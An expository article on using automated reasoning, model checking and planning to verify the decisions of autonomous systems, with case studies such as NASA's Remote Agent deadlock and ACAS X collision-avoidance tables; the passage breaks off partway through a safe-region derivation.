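# Automated reasoning and AI planning as tools for checking the decisions of autonomous systems

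## Decisions, models and the tools that check them

Automated reasoning is the part of computer science that builds programs to perform logical inference by proving theorems, solving systems of constraints, or searching every state a machine can reach. AI planning, a neighbouring field, builds programs that find a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. Engineers also use both to check the choices of autonomous systems, which *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) describes as systems whose software makes decisions without human control. In one early case, the Remote Agent, NASA's on-board planning and control software, deadlocked aboard the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. A model checker had already found the same kind of fault elsewhere in the program.

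A decision is the action a system selects in a situation, such as a car's choice to overtake or a drone's choice to turn back. A policy is a rule, table or neural network that gives an action for every state. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the current state to a goal.

### Inputs and outputs

Every check has three inputs: a decision, plan or policy; a model of the world in which the system acts; and a specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do.

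The simplest common model is the transition system, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). S is the set of states and Act is the set of actions. The relation → contains the triple (s, α, s′) whenever action α can take the system from state s to state s′. I is the set of initial states, AP is a set of atomic propositions such as "the light is green", and L labels each state with the propositions that are true in it. The same action in the same state may lead to several possible next states, and modellers use this to represent other drivers, weather and anything else the system does not control.

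Many specifications list the properties of its surroundings that a system assumes and the properties it guarantees in return. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats this assumption/guarantee style as a basic template for the field. Writing a specification can reveal problems before any tool runs. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks, one advising a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and one forbidding drivers to cross a double white line. If a car is badly parked in a narrow lane, a driver cannot pass it without breaking one of the rules. Every policy that eventually passes the car will then fail the check until a person decides which rule takes priority.

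The tool returns a proof that the specification holds in the model, a counterexample, or no answer. A counterexample is a concrete situation or run in which the specification fails, and an engineer can replay it. The tool gives no answer when it runs out of time or memory, or when its algorithm cannot settle the question. Some tools also write a certificate, a record that lets an independent program confirm the result without repeating the search.

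All of this is verification, in which a tool examines an existing candidate. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) distinguishes verification from synthesis, in which the tool constructs the controller from the specification. Planners were originally synthesis tools, but they can also be used for verification. If a planner finds a better plan than the one a system chose, it shows that the system's choice was not the best available.

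### One decision, a whole policy, an explanation

A tool certifies one decision by checking whether the consequences of taking action a in a given state s meet the specification. Certifying a policy π requires establishing the same for π(s) in every state s that the system can reach, which is a far stronger result and usually takes far more computation. The specification for a single decision has to cover more than the immediate consequences, because an action can be harmless for the next second and still lead to a state with no safe way out.

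Explaining a decision is a separate task from checking whether it is correct. Even a correct decision may need explaining, and a clear explanation doesn't guarantee that the decision was good. A contrastive explanation addresses why a system chose one option rather than another by showing what the alternative would have led to. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists several audiences for explanations: regulators, people who share a task with the machine, and those who investigate an incident or settle liability after it.

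How a tool can check decisions depends on when it runs. Before deployment there is time for a long search, but the tool must allow for every situation the system might meet. During operation the present situation is known, as far as the sensors report it, but the check must finish before the system acts. This is done by a runtime monitor, a program that checks each decision as the system makes it and can block or replace it. Luckcuck describes a design that combines both kinds of check. At design time, a model checker shows that an autonomous vehicle always keeps a safe distance. In operation, a monitor sends the vehicle into a safe stop if the surroundings depart from the model. After an incident, the same kind of monitor can run over recorded logs if they hold enough information. Proposals for an "ethical black box" aim to ensure this by recording a system's sensor input and internal state.

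### What testing leaves open

Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations. Edsger Dijkstra gave the standard objection in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (quoted in Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*). A passed test covers only one run, so other runs may still fail.

If a fault appears in one run out of 10,000, a thousand independent random runs will miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If a thousand runs all pass, we can say at most, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3%, and only for situations drawn in the same way as the tests.

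Faults in autonomous systems also tend to appear only in rare combinations of conditions. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a driverless car with three sensible components. A planner drew the path, a safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could be steered at low speed. During a tight merge beside a concrete barrier, the car could not turn as sharply as the path required and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, so the car could get stuck at the corner, stopping and starting in the middle of the intersection. Analysis traced the behaviour to an unlucky choice of parameters for the geometry of the planned paths and found no inherent flaw in the software design.

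Testing has an advantage over proof because it can exercise the real machine, whereas a proof concerns a model. The case for formal checks is that testing alone is not enough.

### Constraint solvers and theorem provers

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and looks for an assignment that makes it true. For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b) is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment works. The last part forces b to be false, but then the first part requires a to be true and the second requires a to be false. Modern solvers automate this kind of reasoning for very large formulas. They guess a variable's value and work out which other values it forces. When they reach a contradiction, they add a constraint that rules out the combination of values that caused it, then back up and continue. Every known method still takes exponential time in the worst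 case.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver extends this to arithmetic and other kinds of data. It treats each comparison, such as d ≥ 40, as a true/false variable and uses a SAT solver to choose which comparisons hold. A separate arithmetic procedure then checks whether those comparisons can all hold together. If they can't, it returns the conflict to the SAT solver as a new constraint.

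A solver can check a decision rule by searching for a violation. Suppose a car pulls out whenever the gap d to an oncoming vehicle is at least 40 metres, the gap closes at a speed v of up to 25 metres per second, and the manoeuvre takes two seconds. A collision requires d ≤ 2v. Given d ≥ 40, 0 ≤ v ≤ 25 and d ≤ 2v, the solver can return the counterexample d = 45, v = 25. With a threshold of 51 metres, the constraints are unsatisfiable, so no violation exists. This result covers infinitely many combinations of gap and speed, which no finite set of tests could do.

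A theorem prover constructs or checks logical proofs, with or without human guidance. With an interactive prover such as Isabelle/HOL, a person writes the definitions, states the theorem and proposes the main steps. The program fills in routine steps and accepts a proof only if each inference follows from the rules of the logic. Theorem proving can handle systems with infinitely many states, including continuous motion. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground robot keeps its distance from stationary and moving obstacles. The prover KeYmaera carried out 85% of the steps automatically, and the rest needed a person who knew both the robot and the logic. Luckcuck and colleagues attribute the limited use of theorem provers to the difficulty of mastering them.

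Solvers and provers overlap in practice. Luckcuck describes how researchers checked a grasping algorithm for a robotic arm that collects orbital debris. They modelled the algorithm and three safety properties in the program verifier Dafny, which passes its proof obligations to the SMT solver Z3.

### Model checking and temporal logic

A model checker explores every reachable state of a model to see whether a specification holds. The simplest version starts from the initial states, computes their successors, then the successors of those, and keeps a list of states it has already seen. If it reaches a forbidden state, the path to that state is a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, the specification holds.

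Specifications for such tools are often formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite sequences of states. LTL adds four temporal operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". "Always p", written □p, means that p is true in every state of the sequence, and "eventually p", written ◇p, means that p is true in at least one. The other two are "next p" and "p until q", which requires q to become true at some point and p to hold until then. A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, as in □(no collision), while a liveness property means that something good eventually happens, as in ◇(at the checkpoint). Operators can also be combined. □(p → ◇q) requires every p to have a q at the same moment or later, and □◇p requires p to recur forever.

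In an example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, two traffic lights each alternate between red and green. Both begin red and neither waits for the other, so the combined system has four states. The property □¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) requires that the lights are never green together. The search finds a violation in two steps, in which the first light turns green and then the second does. The property □◇g₁, that the first light turns green again and again, also fails. Its counterexample is an endless run in which only the second light ever changes. A designer who objects that no real light waits forever would have to add that to the model as an explicit fairness assumption.

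Two lights with two states each have four combined states, while ten components with ten states each have ten billion. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit of the method.

### Planning tasks

A planning task is a formal statement of the initial state, the goal and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true. Each action a has a set pre(a) of facts that must hold before it, a set add(a) of facts it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts it makes false. The action is applicable in state s if s contains pre(a), and applying it produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state reached before it and the final state contains the goal. The cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and a valid plan is optimal if no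 other valid plan has a lower cost.

A program can easily check whether a plan is valid by executing it step by step, but finding a plan is hard because even thirty facts allow more than a billion states. Planners therefore estimate the remaining distance to the goal and explore promising states first. They also rely on the strong assumptions that every action has one certain effect and that the initial state is completely known.

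### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) drops the assumption of certain effects. Each action leads to next states with stated probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which depend only on the present state and the action, and earns a reward R(s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The best achievable value of a state then satisfies the Bellman equation:

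V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. One can solve the equation by starting with any table of values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. When the discount factor γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

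The equation can test a single decision, because action a is optimal in state s exactly when its bracket attains the maximum. For a finite model with γ below 1, only one table satisfies the equation, so a second program can confirm a claimed solution in a single pass over the states. To evaluate a policy, one replaces the maximum with the bracket for the action that the policy prescribes.

Often the value needed is the probability of reaching a goal. The equations then have no rewards or discount, and the value is 1 for goal states and 0 for states that cannot reach a goal. If the model contains loops, several tables of values may satisfy these equations, and the smallest non-negative one is correct.

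Luckcuck and colleagues describe one project that ran small simulations of a pilotless aircraft to obtain the probabilities for its model, then verified the model with PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. They warn that the analysis does not cover behaviour left out of the environment model, and that such behaviour can still harm the robot.

### Soundness, completeness and the reality gap

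A tool is sound if every specification it reports as satisfied holds in the model. It is complete if it can prove every specification that holds in the model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Many useful tools give up completeness to gain speed. For instance, they may replace the exact set of reachable states with a larger set that is simpler to compute. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the exact set, but a collision in the larger set may be a false alarm because the exact set may not contain it.

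A search that stops after a fixed number of steps makes the opposite compromise. Every counterexample it finds is real in the model, but finding none shows only that no violation occurs within that many steps. Whether "no counterexample found" counts as a proof therefore depends on the kind of tool used. Programs that implement these methods have also had bugs, even when the methods themselves are sound.

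Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that even a flawless tool gives guarantees about the model, not the machine. Robotics researchers call the difference between the two the reality gap. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes classical model-based techniques as often unsuitable where the dynamics are unknown, and reviews methods that work from data instead. A crude model can still be useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests. Luckcuck's team tentatively suggests that simple formal models might do similarly well.

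### Surveys of the field

Two groups have counted which of these methods researchers apply to robots. Luckcuck and colleagues examined 156 papers from a search in May 2018 and kept 63, of which 32 used model checking, three used theorem proving and three used runtime monitoring. They attribute model checking's lead to its automation and to its basic idea, checking every state, which is easy to explain to outsiders. In a follow-up covering 2007 to 2024, Azaiez and colleagues narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers, of which 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification and 18 used theorem proving. Only 31 of the 181 applied formal methods to a machine-learning component. The search terms named those three approaches, which could have favoured them over others. Both surveys include only systems with a physical body, so the counts exclude agents that act purely in software.

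Wongpiromsarn and colleagues instead organize the field by problem. They start with verification, move to synthesis in known, reactive and probabilistic settings, and then cover limited information, runtime protection and learning. The models become more complex along the way, from transition systems to MDPs and then to MDPs in which the system cannot fully observe its own state.

### A rover with three units of battery

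A small example illustrates most of these notions. A rover starts at Base with 3 battery units and must collect a sample at Crater and return. A safe route connects Base and Crater through Ridge, and a steep route connects them directly.

| Action | Battery cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move between Base and Ridge, either way | 1 | Arrives with certainty |
| Move between Ridge and Crater, either way | 1 | Arrives with certainty |
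| Take the steep route between Base and Crater, either way | 1 | Arrives with probability 0.9; strands the rover with probability 0.1 |
| Sample at Crater | 0 | Sample aboard with certainty |

The rover cannot recharge, and its battery may reach 0 only at Base. A stranded rover makes no further moves.

A state consists of the rover's location, its remaining battery units and whether it has the sample, so the initial state is (Base, 3, no sample). In temporal logic, the specification is ◇(at Base ∧ sample aboard) ∧ □(battery = 0 → at Base). In a planning task, the battery rule becomes a precondition that allows a move using the last unit only if it ends at Base. Classical planning cannot represent the 0.1 risk, so the modeller must either ignore it or forbid the steep route. An MDP represents the risk by giving each steep move two possible next states, and the natural quantity to maximise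 is the probability that the rover returns with its sample.

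## Model checking of decision-making software

The rover with three battery units has at most a few dozen states, so a person could check them all by hand. Decision software for a real vehicle has thousands of lines of code, runs several tasks at once, and uses counters that can grow without limit. Before a model checker can search such a program, an engineer or a translation tool has to reduce it to a finite model.

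### From program to error trace

NASA engineers checked the Remote Agent with SPIN, a model checker that reads models written in the PROMELA language. A PROMELA model is a set of processes that run side by side and communicate through shared variables or message channels. To write one, an engineer keeps only the operations in the code that are relevant to the specification and sets small limits on quantities such as the number of tasks.

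SPIN covers every order in which the processes can take their steps. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run exercises only the one the scheduler produces.

SPIN checks a temporal specification by searching for a run that violates it. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used the specification □(broken → ◇informed) in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. It means that whenever a property of the spacecraft breaks, the tasks that depend on it are eventually notified. The negation describes a run in which a property breaks and no notice ever follows. SPIN turns this negation into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads an infinite sequence of states and accepts it if the machine passes through a marked state of its own infinitely often. The automaton here needs only two states. It can stay in the first whatever happens, and it may move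 to the second, marked state when "broken" is true and "informed" is false. It can stay in the second state only while "informed" remains false.

SPIN runs the automaton in step with the model, so each combined state pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. Because there are finitely many pairs, a violating run exists only if the search can reach a loop that passes through the marked state. If SPIN finds such a loop, it prints a counterexample, called an error trace, that shows the path to the loop and the loop itself. If there is no such loop, the specification holds in the model. SPIN saves work by generating states only as the search reaches them, and by trying only one order of two steps when their order makes no difference.

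### Five errors in the Remote Agent's executive

The Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Its planner turned mission goals into plans, its executive carried them out by commanding the spacecraft, and its diagnosis system, Livingstone, tracked the hardware, identified failures and suggested recoveries.

The executive ran many tasks at once, and their needs could conflict, for example if one task needed the camera on while another tried to turn it off. Each task therefore entered a lock in a shared table for any property it needed, and a database recorded which properties actually held. A property counted as broken if a task had locked and achieved it but it no longer held. A background process called the daemon compared the table with the database whenever either changed, and interrupted the tasks that relied on a broken property.

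In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center modelled this part of the executive, turning about 3,000 lines of LISP into 500 lines of PROMELA. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and the verification took about one week. A typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds, so almost all of the time went on human labour.

The group checked two specifications. The release property required every task to release all its locks before it ended, and the group wrote it as an assertion at the end of each task. The abort property, the temporal formula above, required that if a locked property broke, every task that relied on it would terminate, either by itself or because the daemon aborted it.

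The checks exposed five errors. One broke the release property. If the daemon interrupted a task that was about to release a lock, the task could end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such interruptions, but not the release itself. Three errors broke the abort property. The fifth was only an inefficiency that made some code run twice.

One of the abort errors lay in the daemon. Before going to sleep, the daemon tested a set of event counters to make sure that nothing had changed while it was working. SPIN's error trace showed how this precaution could fail:

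1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no inconsistency.
2. It tests the counters. They show no new event, so its next step is to wait for one.
3. Before the wait begins, a property breaks. The database counter goes up and a signal goes out, but the daemon is not yet waiting and misses the signal.
4. The daemon starts to wait without testing the counters again, and the broken property goes undetected.

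The group proposed placing the test and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt. According to Havelund and colleagues, the Remote Agent's programmers thought they would probably not have found these errors any other way.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues recount in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that at about seven the next morning, its operators noticed it had not stopped the ion engine's thrust as expected. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the executive had stopped carrying out its plan because two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

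The first task tested a counter and, if no new event had arrived, waited for one. It did not send the signal that the second task needed until this step was complete. In flight, the event arrived between the test and the wait. The first task missed it and kept waiting, so it never sent the signal, and the second task also waited indefinitely.

This was the same error as in the daemon, but in a part of the executive that the 1997 group had not checked. Havelund and colleagues say this was because the group's purpose was to evaluate the technique, not to validate the whole program, and because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the group had finished.

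More than 300 hours of system-level testing had also missed the error. Nayak and colleagues add that the two tasks had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without locking up. Fast simulators had helped the team fix over 800 bugs in six months, but the most realistic testbeds ran only in real time, and on one of them the team could run just ten tests in four weeks. None of this testing controlled the order in which the scheduler ran the tasks.

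The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a patch. Mission managers chose not to send it to the spacecraft because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. On Friday the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario and completed the remaining 30% of its objectives.

That weekend the Ames group tested whether its tools could have caught the error. Some members read the source code and passed about 700 suspicious lines to a second team without saying where they thought the fault was. The second team wrote a small model in Java and ran it through Java PathFinder, which translated Java into PROMELA so that SPIN could check it. By Sunday morning SPIN had reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for the tool than it first appears, because members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, and the model checker confirmed a suspicion that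 came from reading the code.

The Remote Agent's fault was in the code that executes plans, not the code that chooses them. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund et al., 2001) describes the module from the 1997 study as the one that executes plans, and Nayak's team also traced the flight deadlock to plan-execution code. The planner generated its first plan in flight correctly, even though the file of asteroid goals on board differed from the one on the ground. Tests before the flight suggested that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible start times, but this weakness did not cause the deadlock. The Remote Agent is therefore strong evidence that model checking can find timing faults in concurrent software, but almost no evidence that it can find bad decisions.

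### Checking the model behind a diagnosis

Livingstone's work was closer to decision-making. It predicted sensor readings from a model of the spacecraft. When the real readings differed, it searched for the most likely set of component faults that would explain them and could then suggest a recovery action. An error in the model could lead to the wrong diagnosis and action.

Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, separates the reasoning engine, which its designers can verify once, from the model, which engineers write anew for each application. Pecheur's group and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University built a translator that turns Livingstone models into input for SMV, another model checker. Engineers write the properties in Livingstone's own syntax. For example, the requirement that the temperature t1 is high whenever heater h1 is on becomes:

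AG ((h1.mode = on) -> (t1.temp = high))

AG means "in every state on every path". The translator can also generate standard checks. A Livingstone model lists, for each mode of a component, the conditions under which the component moves to another mode. If two of these conditions hold at once, the model requires two different next modes, which is a contradiction. In one of the standard checks, SMV searches for a state in which this happens.

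Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making spacecraft propellant from the Martian atmosphere. *Verification of Intelligent Control Software*, a later overview by Pecheur, puts the model at about 10⁵⁵ states, which an improved version of SMV could process in minutes. SMV can handle so many states because it represents whole sets of them by logical conditions instead of listing them one by one. The model also suited this method because every state lay within three transitions of the start.

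Livingstone could give a wrong diagnosis even with a correct model, either because its engine used heuristics that could miss the right answer or because the sensors might not supply enough information to tell two faults apart. Pecheur describes Livingstone PathFinder, which checks for the first problem by running the real engine against a simulated spacecraft. It injects faults from a script, backtracks to try other sequences, and reports any case where the diagnosis differs from the injected fault. To check for the second problem, the group ran two copies of the model side by side and used a model checker to look for two runs with identical commands and readings, only one of which contained a fault the operators needed to know about. If such a pair exists, no diagnosis program can tell the runs apart, and the designers need to add a sensor.

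The Ames researchers also translated a small planning model of a robot by hand and found several flaws that testing had missed. The translation left out the model's timing information, so it could not reveal timing faults.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, check the program that chooses what an autonomous system does. They work with "rational agents", programs that store their reasons for acting as explicit data. These reasons are beliefs (facts the program has recorded about itself and its surroundings), goals (conditions it is to bring about) and intentions (goals it is currently pursuing). Each rule in the program specifies a goal, the beliefs that must be present, and the steps to take.

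Their tool, AJPF, builds on a later version of Java PathFinder that runs a Java program directly in a modified virtual machine, without translating it to PROMELA. It follows every possible execution of the agent program. Wherever the program could receive information from its sensors, AJPF tries both the case in which the information arrives and the case in which it does not. The specifications are temporal formulas with extra operators, such as B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends". For a robot that searches rubble for survivors, one of them is:

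□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Under the formula, the robot may conclude that it can leave the area only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A robot whose sensors miss a buried survivor still satisfies the formula.

Fisher and colleagues defend this limit on two grounds. First, no proof about an action's effects can close the reality gap. Second, people judge one another in a similar way, by whether someone made a competent choice with the information available. The method can therefore distinguish an accident caused by wrong information from a case in which the program chose an option that was dangerous according to its own data. However, a system with poor sensors can pass every check and still cause harm, so engineers need separate evidence that its beliefs are accurate.

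Model checking has found errors in the choices programs make. In one scenario, a satellite drifts off its path after fuel vents from a broken line, and its program has to form an intention to return. While trying to prove that the satellite would eventually return, the researchers discovered that a message ordering it to a new position could arrive during the recovery, and that the program could then try to move the satellite to two places at once.

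They also wrote a controller for a pilotless aircraft and checked it against three of Britain's Rules of the Air. One rule requires two aircraft that approach head-on, with a danger of collision, to turn right. Another requires left turns near an aerodrome unless the aircraft has been told otherwise, and the third forbids taxiing without permission. The first became:

□(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right))

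AJPF verified all three formulas, but translating each rule into a formula involved choices. The first formula has no separate term for danger of collision, so its meaning depends on when the sensor software reports an approaching object. The formula for the aerodrome rule applies only to turns made for navigation. Without that restriction, the two rules would conflict whenever aircraft met head-on near an aerodrome. Fisher's team proposed such results as evidence for certification, since safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that a human pilot will try to act safely.

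The approach requires one identifiable component of the system to make the decisions and record its reasons. A neural network that maps camera images to steering commands, for example, contains no list of beliefs to inspect. The 2013 work also does not cover probabilities or programs that learn or make new plans as they run.

### One lane-change requirement, three methods

*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) describes how engineers at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of driving software, and Chalmers University of Technology checked code from a commercial project. The code was a module that manages the stages of a lane change. When a planner requests a move left or right, the module tracks the manoeuvre and sends commands to the component that plans the path.

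The study tested a single requirement, that a car must always change lanes to the side it has indicated. An earlier study had shown that the code could violate this requirement. In some circumstances, the car could signal right, check for traffic on the right, and then move left. The new study examined how three methods would handle this known fault.

| Method and tool | What the engineers wrote | Result |
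|---|---|---|
| Supervisory control theory, with Supremica | A state machine of the code, with 76 locations and 20 variables, and a second one for the requirement | Violation, with a trace of 43 events |
| Model checking, with TLA+ | A 250-line description of the code in logic | Violation, with a trace of 5 steps |
| Deductive verification, with SPARK | A new version of the code, annotated with conditions to prove | Some proofs failed, including the one for the requirement, but the cause remained unclear |

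In Supremica, the engineers wrote the requirement so that the system would enter a dead end if the car finished a lane change on the wrong side. The tool then checked whether the system could reach that dead end. The combined model had 1,522,117 reachable states, and the check took less than a second. In TLA+, the engineers wrote the requirement as a condition that must hold in every state, and the tool searched for a state that violated it. The TLA+ trace is shorter than the Supremica trace partly because one step can cover a whole function call, which the Supremica model splits into several events.

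With SPARK, by contrast, the programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure, and the tool tries to prove that the code guarantees the second condition given the first. A failed proof may mean that the code is wrong, or only that the programmer needs to supply stronger intermediate conditions. Selvaraj and colleagues could not tell which without further manual work. They concluded that it would have been better to break the requirement down into conditions before writing the code. SPARK was better suited to checking for other faults, such as division by zero and numerical overflow, which would be awkward to include in the other two models.

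None of the three methods uncovered a new error, so the study cannot show which is best at finding unknown errors. Selvaraj's team judged that counterexamples gave engineers the most benefit for the effort in an industrial setting, and found choosing the right level of abstraction harder than learning the tools.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report, describes a robotic grasping study in which checking code after it was written caused similar difficulty. The study had 20 requirements, from choosing a grasp point to the force the robot applied, and the report concludes that modular design was central to verifying them.

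### What an abstraction can leave out

Simplifying a program by hand may remove the fault that the check is meant to find. Havelund and colleagues never proved that their PROMELA model preserved the errors in the LISP code, and they say they may have left some out. Every error they found in the model was also in the program, so the model produced no false alarms, but this does not show that it contained all of the program's errors.

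Their Java model of the flight deadlock illustrates the risk. To keep the model finite, they made its event counter return to zero after every third event. If three events arrive after a task has stored the counter's value, the task in the real program carries on because the counter has changed, but the task in the model waits because the counter is back at its old value. The model therefore omits one of the program's behaviours and adds one that the program does not have.

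In response, the group built a tool to automate the step. It replaces the counter with a true/false variable that records whether the task's stored count equals the event's count. The tool works out how each arriving event changes this variable. If the counts were equal before the event, they no longer are, so the variable becomes false. Where the tool cannot determine the new value, it lets the model take either one. A separate program checks the logic behind each replacement. The simplified model then includes everything the original can do, so checks on it are sound but may raise false alarms.

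Even with automation, a person had to choose the true/false variables, and a poor choice would give a model too coarse to prove anything. The tool also worked only on Java, so the group had first translated the Remote Agent's LISP by hand. Running the actual program, as AJPF and Livingstone PathFinder do, avoids the need for a separate model of the software, but each step takes more computation and the search covers fewer situations.

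Pecheur notes a further limit of small models, which is that a property that holds for a system of four components might fail for five. Some researchers therefore treat model checking as a way to prove systems wrong. When it finds no errors, they have more confidence in the system but do not consider it proved correct.

### Automatic checks of satellite designs

Engineers can also avoid hand translation by checking the design before anyone writes the code. *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs* (Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes software that translates diagrams of a satellite's operating modes for four model checkers: SPIN, NuSMV (a successor to SMV), and Prism and Storm, which can also calculate probabilities. The software also generates the specifications, which require that the satellite can reach every mode in the diagram and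 can always eventually move on from each one.

Sensible rules can produce a deadlock. For example, a spacecraft might be allowed in its "operate" mode only if the payload is on, and in its "idle" mode only if the payload is off. If the mode and the payload can change only one at a time, a spacecraft that is operating can never stop, because it cannot go idle while the payload is on and the payload cannot switch off while the spacecraft is operating. The designer has to make the two changes happen together.

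The researchers found several deadlocks of this general kind while drawing up their test design. Some came from simple drawing mistakes, while others were design errors that they had not noticed in the diagrams. The design was a representative example made for the experiment, not for a satellite under construction.

Chrszon and colleagues then enlarged the design to test the tools' limits. Without messages between components, NuSMV checked a version with 254 state machines and 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states in under a minute. When components exchanged messages through queues of up to three messages, even the best tool could check no more than 26 state machines for deadlocks within its 10 gigabytes of memory. They think that this is still enough for most early designs, which rarely have as many as 250 components. However, the diagrams do not include timing, and a check that finds no errors does not show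 that the flight software will follow them.

Checking large numbers of states is also harder when a system includes components that learn. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes formal methods for such aerospace systems as still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons. It also criticises standard spacecraft testing for often replaying recorded data, which cannot show how a decision changes what the vehicle encounters next.

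## Proofs and probabilities for an aircraft collision-avoidance table

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, it advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. It makes this main decision using a table of scores that an optimisation program computed in advance, rather than hand-written rules like those of the lane-change module, which a tool could follow one by one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the ACAS X project to replace TCAS, the rule-based system that large passenger aircraft must carry.

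Both systems are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that advice cannot always prevent one, because two aircraft may already be head-on at the same height and too close to manoeuvre. Every possible table therefore fails the specification □(no NMAC), so a checker needs a test that a good table could pass. Jeannin's team asked whether the table gives a provably safe advisory wherever one exists. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, asked how likely an NMAC is when a pilot receives the table's advice.

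### How the optimiser fills the table

The 2014 study rebuilt an early version of ACAS X from its published description as a Markov decision process. Each state records the height difference between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the last advisory, and whether the pilot is following it. A separate clock counts down from 40 seconds to 0, when the aircraft reach the same horizontal position.

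In the model, the intruder (the other aircraft) changes its vertical speed at random, and so does the pilot's own aircraft whenever the pilot is not following an advisory. The pilot starts to follow a new "climb" or "descend" advisory with probability 1/6 in each second, so the average delay is five seconds. If the advisory stays the same for 20 seconds, about 2.6% of pilots will still not have responded.

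The designers gave each unwanted event a cost. An NMAC costs most, while alerting the pilot, strengthening an advisory and reversing it from "climb" to "descend" all cost less. Returning to "clear of conflict", the message that no action is needed, earns a small reward. The program then computes a score for each state s and advisory a, starting at zero seconds and working back to 40:

T₀(s) = the cost of an NMAC if s is one, and 0 otherwise

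Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) minₐ′ Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of the advisory. The formula is the Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards and a fixed number of steps. In flight, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Real heights and speeds rarely fall on the table's grid points, so the system interpolates by taking a weighted average of the expected costs at the surrounding points.

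The costs produce some behaviour that looks odd. If both aircraft are level at the same height, the policy waits a long time before it alerts the pilot, because random movements will probably separate them and it's better to see which way the intruder goes before alerting. In some states just before a collision, the table gives no advisory, which von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute to the choice of costs.

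The early version had 4,815,720 states. Jeannin's team examined run 13, a later version for airliners with 16 possible advisories. It combines two tables, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 grid points. The system also computes "online" scores in flight, which adjust the result for factors such as nearness to the ground and coordination with other aircraft.

### Deriving a safe region

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of intruder positions and speeds for which following the advisory cannot lead to an NMAC. They assumed that the system has exact values for all positions and speeds, that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed. In their model, the pilot may respond in any way that meets the advisory's minimum.

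Consider the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" with an intruder in level flight. The pilot must accelerate upwards at g/4 or more, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the target speed. Let v be its present vertical speed, V the target and k the minimum acceleration. The slowest response that still complies, called the nominal path, has this height after t seconds:

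n(t) = vt + kt²/2, for t up to (V − v)/k

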